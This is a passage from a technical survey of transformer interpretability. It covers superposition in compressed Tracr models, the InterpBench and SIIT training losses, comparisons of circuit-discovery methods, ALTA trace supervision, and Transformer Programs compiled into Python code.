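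Lindner and colleagues found an example of such sharing in `frac_prevs`, where position features overlap. This is compatible with a ratio of 1 or less, because some pairs of directions can overlap even when the stream has fewer effective features than dimensions.

Variables that carry the same information, such as the letter "x" and `is_x`, make this more likely. An autoencoder would use one direction for both to reduce activity, so two overlapping program features would add only one to the count. Lindner and colleagues examined individual overlaps in a counting program, while Bereska and colleagues measured the total for reversal and sorting. The experiments suggest that compression can make particular features share directions, but they do not show a compiled program storing more effective features than it has dimensions.

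### Other reasons why the ratio might stop at 1

The frozen layers are one possible cause, since even a little interference can disrupt them. The transformers trained from scratch had no frozen weights and did not have to imitate a compiled model, yet they had the same number of effective features, so Tracr's weights probably don't explain why the tasks use only 10 or 12 features. But a freely trained transformer might still work with six or eight dimensions by letting features overlap, while a compressed one fails because its layers cannot adapt. Training transformers from scratch at those widths would test this.

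The added ReLU also lacks the learned bias that the toy models had. Elhage and colleagues used ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is the bias, and explained that a negative bias helps the network discard small amounts of noise. A ReLU alone removes only negative numbers, so in the pentagon arrangement it lets through the 0.31 that an active feature adds to each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 would cancel it. Without a bias, the compressed Tracr models could use opposite directions, as in the example with four values, but they had no simple way to remove positive interference.

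The autoencoder could also have missed some features. The method gave ratios above 1 for the toy models, and more than ten effective features per dimension for an early MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, although with a different, much larger autoencoder. But these results do not show that a λ of 0.1 was right for the compressed programs. Bereska and colleagues also measured compressed models with perfect accuracy. Superposition usually causes some errors, so this choice favours models that have little of it.

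The small size of the tasks is harder to rule out. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a formula for the least interference possible when a linear readout recovers n features from d dimensions. If the readout recovers each feature at full strength, the average squared interference between two features is at least

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

For three features in two dimensions, this is 1/4, which matches the overlap of 1/2 between directions 120 degrees apart. For 12 features in eight dimensions, it is about 0.045, so a typical active feature adds about 0.21 to the reading of another. With 1,200 features in 800 dimensions, there are still 1.5 features per dimension, but the typical interference is about 0.02. Superposition therefore causes much less interference in a large network, as long as the number of active features grows more slowly than the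 number of dimensions.

A small network can still have superposition, as the toy model with five features in two dimensions shows. But both tested programs were small and kept their variables active, so we cannot tell from the experiment which property mattered more. A better test would vary how often the features are active while keeping the program and its size the same. Bereska and colleagues propose varying sparsity in synthetic tasks, but for separate research on whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

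### A network that seemed to compute in superposition

A network can also appear to use superposition when it does not. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. They wanted a test case with a known answer for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network seemed to perform computation in superposition, that is, to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and their method found a separate component for each of the 100 functions.

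The network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and should output x + ReLU(x) for each number x. A fixed random vector of length 1 represents each input in a 1,000-dimensional stream. The 50 neurons read from this stream and add their results to it, and the network then reads the answers using the same vectors.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that this arrangement changes the task. Write W_E for the matrix whose columns are the random vectors. The residual stream should carry x to the output unchanged, but the vectors overlap slightly, so it delivers W_EᵀW_E x. To produce the right answer, the neurons must make up the difference as well as compute the ReLUs. Their target is therefore

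ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

M mixes each input into the outputs for the others. It comes from the same kind of overlap matrix that describes a compressed Tracr model. Its entries are small, typically around 0.03, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles.

A simple solution without superposition would compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. For an input spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 functions is half of that, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and handled all 100 inputs about equally well, as one would expect from computation in superposition.

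To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained an equivalent network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, so that they could vary M alone. With M set to zero and sparse inputs, the network no longer did better than the simple solution. With a random M, the advantage returned and grew with the size of M, until the entries reached a typical size of about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on a task without mixing, its error immediately returned to the level of the simple solution. This ruled out the possibility that mixing only helped training find a solution that would work without it.

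Adding noise to the target makes the task easier, probably because 50 neurons can pass on only about 50 independent directions. When a single positive input is active, the target is x + Mx. If M is zero, all 100 directions matter equally, and dropping half of them loses half of the signal. A nonzero M makes some directions stronger and others weaker, so the network can drop the weak ones and lose less. The weights fit this explanation, because the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 strongest directions of I + M. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by factorising M alone also beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained.

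When a compiled program is compressed into a narrow network, low error suggests superposition only if the comparison solution is scored against the same target, and overlaps in the residual stream can change that target unnoticed. Treating all features equally is not enough evidence either, because the network of Braun and colleagues did so without computing in superposition. Its builders also mistakenly believed they knew what it computed, so even a small network built as a test case can have the wrong ground truth.

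### How the loss affects superposition

Removing the mixing produced computation in superposition only when the loss was also changed. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the 50 neurons without the residual connection. Heimersheim also worked on the two earlier papers about this network. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the solution without superposition had about 28 times the loss. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

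The exponent determines how heavily the loss penalises large errors. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one function and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, so the two options are almost equally good. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so a fourth-power loss strongly favours spreading the error across both functions.

In the new network, each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. To test whether these combinations identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation strengths produced by one input and placed them on another input's neurons. The strongest output always corresponded to the second input. This result is better evidence that inputs share neurons than a low loss alone.

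Borobia and colleagues found that the loss had a similar effect in 400 small networks that varied in width, number of features and sparsity. After training with squared error, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum squared interference. After training with the fourth power of the error, its interference was within 0.02% of the minimum. But random directions came equally close, so an efficient arrangement of features is not evidence that training has organised them.

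These results suggest that the compressed reversal and sorting programs may also have avoided superposition because their training loss was mostly the squared difference between the original and compressed activations. Elhage and colleagues' toy models showed superposition despite using squared error, but those models also had sparse, independent features and a bias before the ReLU. Compressing the same programs with a fourth-power loss, and then with a bias, would show whether the limit of one feature per dimension comes from the algorithms or from the way Bereska and colleagues compressed them.

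## Training ordinary transformers to carry a compiled program's circuit

Compression keeps the compiler's weights, including those of components that do nothing. To build InterpBench, a collection of test networks, Gupta and colleagues discarded the compiler's weights, kept only the circuit, and trained a new transformer from random weights to carry out the same computation in the same places. Its weights come from gradient descent, so they look much more like those of an ordinary network. But the compiler no longer guarantees the circuit, so researchers have to test whether training produced it.

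### Assigning roles before training

Gupta and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP layer as one component. Before training, they assign the role of each component in the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new network. They match MLP to MLP and assign each compiled head's role to a randomly chosen head.

The new networks have up to four heads per attention layer, whereas Tracr models usually have one or two. This leaves some heads without a role, and a method that searches for the circuit has to rule them out. For `frac_prevs`, MLP 1 has to compute `is_x`, and one head in Attention 2 has to average it. With four heads in each of its two attention layers, the network has ten components, and the other eight have no role.

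### The three losses

Let P be the compiled model, N the network in training and y(b) the correct output for an input b. P(b; V ← s) is the output of P on the base input b after an interchange intervention that gives component V the value it has on the source input s. N(b; V ← s) means the same for the new network. The component of N that takes over the role of V is π(V), and U is any component without a role. The training losses are then

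L_behaviour = Σ ℓ(y(b), N(b))

L_interchange = Σ ℓ(P(b; V ← s), N(b; π(V) ← s))

L_strictness = Σ ℓ(y(b), N(b; U ← s))

Here ℓ measures the difference between two outputs, using cross-entropy for categorical answers and squared error for numerical ones. The sums run over inputs or pairs of inputs, and training picks V and U at random each time.

The behaviour loss is the ordinary training loss for the task. The interchange loss requires the network to respond to a swap as the compiled model does. Both come from Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), developed by Geiger, Wu and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss, which requires the output to stay the same when a component without a role receives a value from another input. They call the resulting method Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT).

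For `frac_prevs`, with the base input x, a, c, x and the source input a, x, x, x, the losses ask for these outputs:

| Component swapped | Required output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | behaviour |
| the MLP that computes `is_x` | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | interchange |
| a head without a role | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | strictness |

For each batch of 512 input pairs, the original procedure updates the network's parameters three times, once per loss. The behaviour and interchange losses have a weight of 1, while the strictness loss has a weight ranging from 0.4 for most tasks to 10 for `frac_prevs`. Components with no role in the circuit keep influencing the output if the strictness weight is too low, but the network follows the circuit less well if it is too high. In a trial on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 worked best on average. Some tasks were much more sensitive than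 others to this weight and to the random seed, so training a network to carry a circuit can take some tuning. Training one network usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

### Why interchange training alone is not enough

Without the strictness loss, components that should have no role in the computation can end up doing part of it. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-component network, in which only one component has a role, and a program that computes 3x + 2.

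Suppose component A has the role of computing 3x. Component B has no role, but it computes 2x, which A adds to x. Component C also has no role and always outputs 2. The network's output is A + C. The table shows what happens on the base input 1 when each component in turn is given the value it has on the source input 4.

| Component swapped | A | B | C | Output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
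| none | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 12 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The behaviour and interchange losses are both zero because the network's output is correct when nothing is swapped and when A is swapped. But B does most of the computation. If an interpretability method correctly included B in the circuit, the benchmark would count this as an error. The strictness loss prevents this by penalising the wrong output in the third row.

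The strictness loss doesn't penalise C, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that components without a role can still contribute a constant to the output, and that the loss only keeps these components constant on inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs, they could affect the output in ways the circuit doesn't describe.

### The 86 models

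InterpBench contains 85 networks based on RASP programs and one based on a circuit from a real language model. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs from a few examples, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, an existing collection. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, detecting spam by keywords and checking whether a word has an odd or even number of letters.

The remaining network performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence such as "Ana and Ben sat down, and Ben passed the salt to", it should continue with "Ana". Researchers had proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and Gupta and colleagues trained a six-layer network to carry a simplified version of it. One step of the circuit finds the repeated name, another passes this information on, and the last raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. Each step uses a whole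 layer of its own. This network shows that the method also works for circuits that nobody has written in RASP.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the RASP-based networks and the IOI network. They trained the 16 until they scored 100% on two measures. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the network's output matches the compiled model's when both undergo the same swap. The second, a strict version, is how often the network's output stays the same when a component with no role in the circuit is swapped. Because training continued until both scores were perfect, the scores show that such networks can exist, but further tests are needed to judge how well the circuit describes them.

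### Removing components one at a time

One such test is to replace a single component's output and count how often the network's answer changes. Gupta and colleagues tried replacing the output with its value on another input, its average value, and zero.

Replacing a component's values with those from another input clearly separated the planted circuits from the other components. In 11 of the 16 networks, replacing any component of the circuit changed almost every answer. Replacing a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of answers in the `frac_prevs` network, 4% in a network that extracts the unique tokens from a sequence, and at most 1% in every other network. Networks trained without the strictness loss did much worse on this test, because components outside the circuit often had large effects. Replacing components with their average values led to the same conclusion, although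 the effects inside the circuit were smaller.

One exception was the network that copies its input, where a component that the benchmark counts as part of the circuit had no effect. The benchmark takes this label from the compiled program, but the trained network doesn't seem to need the component.

Replacing outputs with zeros gave different results. In half of the 16 networks, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed at least 1% of the answers. The effect was largest in a network that subtracts the fraction of closing tokens from the fraction of opening tokens, where half of the components outside the circuit each changed about 75% of the answers or more when zeroed, and at least one changed all of them. In the spam detector, zeroing parts of the circuit changed no answers, while zeroing a component outside it changed 10% of them.

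Constant contributions probably explain much of this. Zeroing C in the 3x + 2 example changes the output from 5 to 3, although C carries no information about the input. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the components that had a large effect despite being outside the circuit had small outputs that varied little. This fits the explanation, but they couldn't account for all of these components. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A method that zeroes components to decide which ones matter could lose points for correctly reporting that the network depends on C.

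### Removing everything outside the circuit

If the circuit is a complete description, it should also work when all the other components are removed together. Gupta and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of every component outside the circuit with its average output. The 14 networks with categorical tasks kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The two with numerical tasks did worse. The network that compares opening and closing tokens was right on 53% of inputs, and the `frac_prevs` network was right on none.

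Gupta and colleagues give two reasons. First, a numerical answer had to be within 0.05 of the original to count as right, whereas a categorical answer only had to keep the highest score. Second, replacing many components at once can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Both points are fair, but the errors for `frac_prevs` were not small. Only 29% of its answers were within 0.1 of the original, 84% were within 0.25, and 99% were within 0.5. The answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would score 100% at the last tolerance.

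The original strictness loss allows this failure because it swaps only one component at a time. If eight components each shift the answer by 0.04, each passes the test alone, but together they can shift it by 0.32.

Components may also compensate for each other. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suggested that two heads without a role could both duplicate the work of the circuit. A later MLP could then compare the copies and ignore the swapped one. To discourage such backups, they gave each component without a role a 50% chance of being swapped, so that training covered many combinations.

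They also replaced the three separate adjustments per batch with a single one based on the sum of the losses. This had worked poorly before, but it succeeded when they lowered the β₂ parameter of the optimiser, Adam, from 0.999 to 0.9, which gave less weight to older gradients. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 networks they added later. Many of these score slightly below perfect. For example, the network that counts how often each token occurs scores 99.6% on the strict measure. The tests that remove components cover only the earlier networks, so it is unclear how much the change helps when everything outside the circuit is removed.

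### How realistic the networks are

To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues trained "natural" networks on the same tasks using only the correct answers. For `frac_prevs`, they then compared the distributions of weights in the first MLP's output matrix using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 6.87 between the natural and compiled networks and 0.16 between the natural and SIIT networks.

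SIIT therefore removes one of the most obvious faults of compiled models, their large number of zero weights. But a histogram of weights doesn't show how they are arranged. Shuffling all the entries of the matrix would destroy the computation without changing the histogram.

In a second comparison, Gupta and colleagues tested how the networks respond to an interpretability method called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). ACDC works backwards from the output, testing connections between components one by one, and removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The researchers ran ACDC with a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and recorded the accuracy that remained. If two networks respond similarly, their accuracies should rise and fall at similar thresholds.

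| Trained or compiled network | KL divergence from natural weights | Correlation with natural networks under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT, without strictness | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The correlations are averages over five tasks. SIIT networks resemble natural networks more than compiled networks do, but networks trained without strictness resemble them slightly more. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because training without strictness restricts fewer components. Ordinary training does not keep unused components from affecting the output, so it would be unsurprising if strictness made networks somewhat less realistic. However, they consider the differences too small to support a firm conclusion.

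For these comparisons, Gupta and colleagues gave the SIIT and natural networks the same architecture as the compiled model. The benchmark networks have extra heads with no role, and the strictness loss affects more of their components, so the measurements don't directly show how natural the benchmark networks are.

The planted circuits are also unusually concentrated. In the IOI network, replacing a typical component of the circuit with its value on another input changed 99% of answers. In GPT-2 small, doing the same to a typical component of the published circuit changed only 1.4%, and some components outside that circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 spreads the computation more widely or has more redundancy. They cite this as a reason to test methods on networks with known circuits, since GPT-2's published circuit may be incomplete. But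 a method that succeeds on the planted circuit may still be unable to handle redundancy, one of the main difficulties in a real model.

Even a perfect match in weights and responses would leave the algorithm artificial, since Gupta and colleagues choose it in advance.

### Comparing methods for finding circuits

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC tests each connection by intervening on it. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the output, and a variant masks connections instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between two inputs, so the estimate depends less on any one point.

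They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
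|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat the original form of subnetwork probing on the new benchmark, although the two had been about equal in an earlier comparison based mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand. ACDC's advantage over probing connections is much less certain, because the effect is tiny and the p-value would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

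ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly in performance. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference.

The ranking may also reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until both intervention scores reached 100%. In a categorical task, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to an answer's logit is the probability of that answer, minus 1 if the answer is correct. If a network assigns the correct answer a probability of 99.99%, none of these gradients is larger than 0.0001 in magnitude. EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, so this could put them at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on a language model, whose next-token predictions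 are often uncertain. Integrated gradients may avoid the problem by also sampling points where the network's predictions are less certain.

A more recent comparison makes this explanation less convincing. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran all five methods on 15 InterpBench networks and a new network made in the same way. Across all possible thresholds, the median AUROC was 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP with integrated gradients, 0.960 for plain EAP and about 0.85 for both forms of subnetwork probing. The networks again came from SIIT, yet plain EAP, which had come last in the original study, scored well above probing.

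The ranking of methods also depends on how the AUROC is calculated. EAP with integrated gradients moved ahead of ACDC when Tan and colleagues calculated it from circuits of ten fixed sizes. A high AUROC doesn't mean a method returns a good circuit. The true circuits typically contain only 5.7% of the connections, so a method can rank most connections correctly and still make many mistakes at the top of its list. When ACDC could return no more connections than the true circuit has, typically 71% of the connections it chose were correct, and it found 56% of the circuit.

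Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't find circuits in these small networks won't explain a large language model. This inference is reasonable for methods whose assumptions hold equally well in both. But if a method fails because of tiny gradients, its failure is weak evidence about how it would perform on networks with larger ones.

The labels also don't describe what happens inside an attention head. SIIT controls what a head does as a whole, but not how the work is divided between selecting positions to attend to and determining what to copy from them. The benchmark therefore can't score explanations of that division.

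### Fewer distinct circuits than networks

The 86 networks contain far fewer different circuits. Tan and colleagues needed many distinct examples to train a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, to recognise circuits in transformers it had not seen. Of the 84 networks they considered, which excluded IOI, they rejected 48 whose circuits duplicated those of eight others. They also found that one of the released models was defective.

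The list of tasks helps explain the duplication. Many programs apply a fixed function to each number, such as squaring it, tripling it or taking its sine. With a limited vocabulary, each of these is just a lookup table in an MLP, so the answers differ but the circuit can be the same. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had already noticed that some of the early tasks didn't work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. They considered five of them the most robust, including `frac_prevs` and the tasks that remove repeated tokens. A method's average score over the collection can therefore depend heavily on how well it handles a few simple circuits.

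To add variety, Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench. They reloaded each trained network and checked whether it gave the same answers as its program on new inputs. Twenty-one failed this check and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. The check involves no interventions, so it tests only whether a network can do the task, not whether it has the right circuit. The 59 TracrBench programs already in InterpBench had trained successfully, so the new candidates may have been unusually difficult. Even so, SIIT can't yet turn an arbitrary RASP program into a usable test network without considerable effort.

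The trained graph network reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test networks, competitive with existing methods. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks with planted circuits. This caution matters because any method that learns from such networks might learn to recognise side effects of SIIT that don't occur in ordinary models, such as the near-constant outputs of components without a role.

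### Planting several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs one task, so it has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to plant several circuits that share MLP layers. They hoped to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, as many neurons in language models do.

They chose four tasks: checking whether brackets are balanced, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. For each task, they wrote a circuit by hand and confirmed that SIIT could train that circuit alone into a network. They then combined the circuits. Each task kept its own attention heads, while the MLPs had to serve several tasks. A number at the start of the input identified the task, and they assigned a spare head to read it.

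In such a network, an interchange intervention can give a task a token that has no meaning in it. For example, swapping only the task number can leave the bracket task with the letter "c". Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced any such token with a random valid one. If they had allowed swaps only between inputs for the same task, training could never have taught the spare head to read the task number.

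Almost all random strings of brackets are unbalanced, so a network can be right about 99% of the time by always answering "unbalanced". Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore mixed balanced strings with strings that are unbalanced in different ways. This mix also made a swap more likely to change the answer.

Only one task is active at a time, which favours superposition because features from different tasks are never needed together. But four small tasks may not have more features than the network has dimensions. Anders and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they would need many more tasks or a narrower network.

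They ran out of time before checking whether any neurons were polysemantic or training a sparse autoencoder on the networks. They also pointed out that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, it might have missed them, or SIIT might not have produced them. SIIT specifies which component carries a variable, but not how the component represents it. Researchers would need separate evidence about that representation before they could use it to grade an autoencoder.

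### Training on a program's intermediate values

Researchers can also train a network directly on a program's intermediate values, instead of comparing outputs after a swap. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *ALTA*, using a new programming language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr. Unlike RASP, ALTA allows loops, which it implements by applying the same layer repeatedly.

Their method, trace supervision, begins by running a program on every training input and recording all its variables before and after each layer. An MLP layer then learns to turn the values recorded before it into the values recorded after it. The compiler supplies all the other weights. The variables keep the compiler's tidy encodings, so the method does little to make the network more realistic. It is meant to test whether a transformer can learn a particular algorithm when given help with every step.

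Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, which means deciding whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One program works from left to right, updating one position per layer. For the input 1, 0, 1, the first position is already finished. The second position combines its 0 with the 1 on its left to get 1, and the third combines its 1 with that result to get 0, so the number of ones is even. They wrote two versions of this program, one that finds the left neighbour by relative position and one that uses absolute position numbers. A third program counts all the ones in a single step and then looks up whether the total is odd.

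The training inputs had up to 20 digits, and the test inputs had up to 40.

| Program used for supervision | Accuracy up to 20 digits | Accuracy above 20 digits | Accuracy with more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Left to right, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Count, then look up | 100% | 78% | 50% |

With relative positions, training covered every case the MLP needed, because each step involves only a digit and its neighbour. The MLPs for the other two programs failed because training never covered position numbers above 20 for one, or totals above 20 for the other. All three original programs are correct at every length tested, so learning every recorded step perfectly was not enough to reproduce two of them outside the training range. SIIT has the same problem with weaker supervision, because its losses compare only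 outputs, and only on training inputs.

Shaw and colleagues also trained eight kinds of transformer on the correct answers alone. All were perfect on inputs of up to 20 digits, but their accuracy on longer inputs was between 49% and 65%. Their errors resembled those of the counting program, even though some networks had enough layers to work from left to right on the training inputs. Supervising the steps can therefore lead a network to learn an algorithm that it would not otherwise learn. This makes the network easier to explain but less like one that has learned the task by itself.

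A looser form of trace supervision might also improve the representations. For future work, Shaw and colleagues propose letting the network choose its own encoding, as long as a linear classifier can recover each program variable from the residual stream. No part of the network would then need compiled weights.

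## Training transformers that convert exactly into Python programs

Compression and SIIT both start with a program that a person has written. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead obtained the program from training. They restricted a transformer so that each component had to follow a simple rule, trained it on a task, and then converted the learned rules into Python. They call such a network a Transformer Program. It learns its algorithm during training, and the Python code describes the trained network exactly, but its architecture differs from that of an ordinary transformer in almost every part.

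### Heads that read and write named variables

As in a Tracr model, the residual stream holds named variables, each with its own dimensions. It starts with two variables, the token and its position. In the simplest version, every variable is categorical with k possible values, so it takes up k dimensions.

An attention head uses three variables. It reads the query variable at the position it is computing an output for, compares it with the key variable at other positions, and copies the value variable from the position it selects. In an ordinary transformer, each of these can be any mixture of the dimensions in the stream. In a Transformer Program, a gate picks exactly one variable for each role. If the stream holds m variables, a gate is a list π of m numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The head then reads the stream through the matrix

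W = [π₁I; π₂I; …; π_m I]

where I is the k by k identity matrix. With three variables and the gate 0, 1, 0, for example, W copies the second variable and ignores the other two.

A second restriction is that each query value matches exactly one key value. Each head has a k by k table of zeros and ones, with a row for each query value, a column for each key value, and a single 1 in every row. Friedman and colleagues call this a one-to-one mapping, although several query values may match the same key value.

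The head then attends to a single position. It chooses the nearest match other than the current position, which it uses only if nothing else matches. If no position matches, it attends to the first position, which holds a start marker. Attending to one position keeps the output categorical, because the head copies one of the k values instead of averaging several.

Finally, the head appends its output to the stream as a new variable. No component can overwrite or add to an existing variable. A network with L layers of H such heads therefore ends up with (2 + L×H)×k dimensions at each position.

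### Finding the number that followed a letter

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the design with a task small enough to trace by hand. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to output the number that followed that letter earlier in the sequence. Within one sequence, a letter always has the same number after it. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. If the final letter has not appeared before, the answer is "unknown".

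The network has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. There are ten possible tokens (four letters, four numbers, a start marker and a padding token) and ten positions, so k is 10. A mask stops each position from attending to itself or to anything after it.

After training, the first head used the position as both its query and its key, and copied the token. Its table matched position 2 with position 1, position 3 with position 2, and so on. This gave each position a new variable containing the previous token. The second head used the current token as its query and this new variable as its key. Its table matched each letter with itself, so the head found an earlier position that came just after the same letter and copied that position's token.

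| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of head 1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Output of head 2 | start | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

At position 7, the query is "a". Head 1 wrote "a" at only one earlier position, position 2, which contains the token 1, so head 2 copies 1. At the second "b", head 2 copies the 2 from position 4. The first "a" and the first "b" have no match, so head 2 returns the start marker, which the final classifier has to turn into "unknown". The table matches every number with the padding token, which doesn't occur here, so head 2 also returns the start marker for numbers.

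Each position ends up with four variables: the token, the position and the two outputs. The formula gives (2 + 2×1)×10 = 40 dimensions.

The trained network answered every test sequence correctly. Its two heads form an induction head, a pattern that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found and named in transformers trained without these restrictions. The constrained network therefore learned a realistic algorithm for this task, although with only two heads it had few other ways to solve it.

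In the learned code, the first head matches position 9 with position 0 instead of position 8, which a human programmer would probably have avoided. This does no harm because position 9 is the last, so no later position uses information about what came before it.

### Counting heads, lookup tables and the final classifier

Copying one token at a time is a clumsy way to count, so Friedman and colleagues added a second type of head for harder tasks. A numerical head has the same kind of matching table, but it can select any number of positions, including none, and it sums their values. One numerical variable in the stream is always 1, so summing it over the matching positions counts them. This single head computes the equivalent of `selector_width` in RASP, which Tracr needs both a head and an MLP to implement.

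Numerical variables can only be whole numbers within a known range. For example, if the input has at most 8 tokens, a first-layer count is at most 8, and a second-layer head that adds up such counts outputs at most 64.

Each MLP reads two variables, again chosen by gates, and outputs one new categorical variable. The MLP is an ordinary small neural network with one hidden layer, and its weights may be as hard to interpret as any other network's. But because the variables have a limited range, the converter can run the MLP on every possible input and record the results in a lookup table. Two categorical variables with eight values each, for example, have only 64 combinations. The table completely describes what the MLP does, so nobody has to interpret its weights.

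A linear classifier turns the variables into an answer. It has a weight for each combination of a variable's value and a possible answer. At each position, it adds up the weights that apply to each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Friedman and colleagues describe this design in their conference slides as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous classifier. The weights are ordinary decimal numbers, which the conversion to Python does not simplify. They become important when dozens of variables in a program contribute to the same answer.

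### Learning discrete choices by gradient descent

The gates and matching tables consist of discrete choices, which gradient descent can't adjust in small steps. There are also too many combinations to try them all. Even the network for the letter task has about 2 × 10²² possible settings, not counting the classifier. The first head has 8 combinations of gates, the second has 27, and each head has 10¹⁰ possible tables.

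Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability distribution over the choices. Each option i has a learned score φᵢ. At every training step, the network draws a blend of the options with a method called Gumbel-Softmax:

weight of option i = exp((φᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((φⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The g terms are random noise that makes training try different options, and the temperature τ sets how sharp the blend is. Suppose two options have scores of 1.0 and 0.4 after adding noise. At a temperature of 3, their weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, so a head reads a mixture of two variables and both scores receive useful gradients. At a temperature of 0.01, the second weight is about 10⁻²⁶, so the choice is effectively discrete.

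Training lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 by the same proportion at each step. The attention pattern used the same kind of blending. Training minimised the cross-entropy between predictions and correct answers, averaged over random draws of the choices and estimated from one draw per step. For the algorithmic tasks, a run lasted 250 passes through the data and took five to fifteen minutes on one GPU. Friedman and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points for each configuration and kept the one that did best on validation data.

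### Converting the network into code

The network with blended choices is called the soft model. It is converted into the hard model by taking the most probable option for each choice and making each categorical head attend to a single position. The two models can give different answers, and *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports large losses of accuracy from this conversion.

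Converting the hard model into the extracted program requires no further learning or judgement. Each matching table becomes a Python function with a series of if-statements, and a library function then finds the nearest matching position. Each MLP becomes a function that looks up the output for its two inputs. The converter works out what each variable can contain, so when a variable holds a token, the code shows the token itself, such as `"a"`, instead of an index number.

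A direct translation is very long. The converter shortens it without changing what the program computes. It merges query values that match the same key, makes an MLP's most common output the default, and removes branches that can never run. These steps reduced a program that checks brackets of one type from 9,975 lines to 892, and a counting program from 324 lines to 160.

### Results on short sequences

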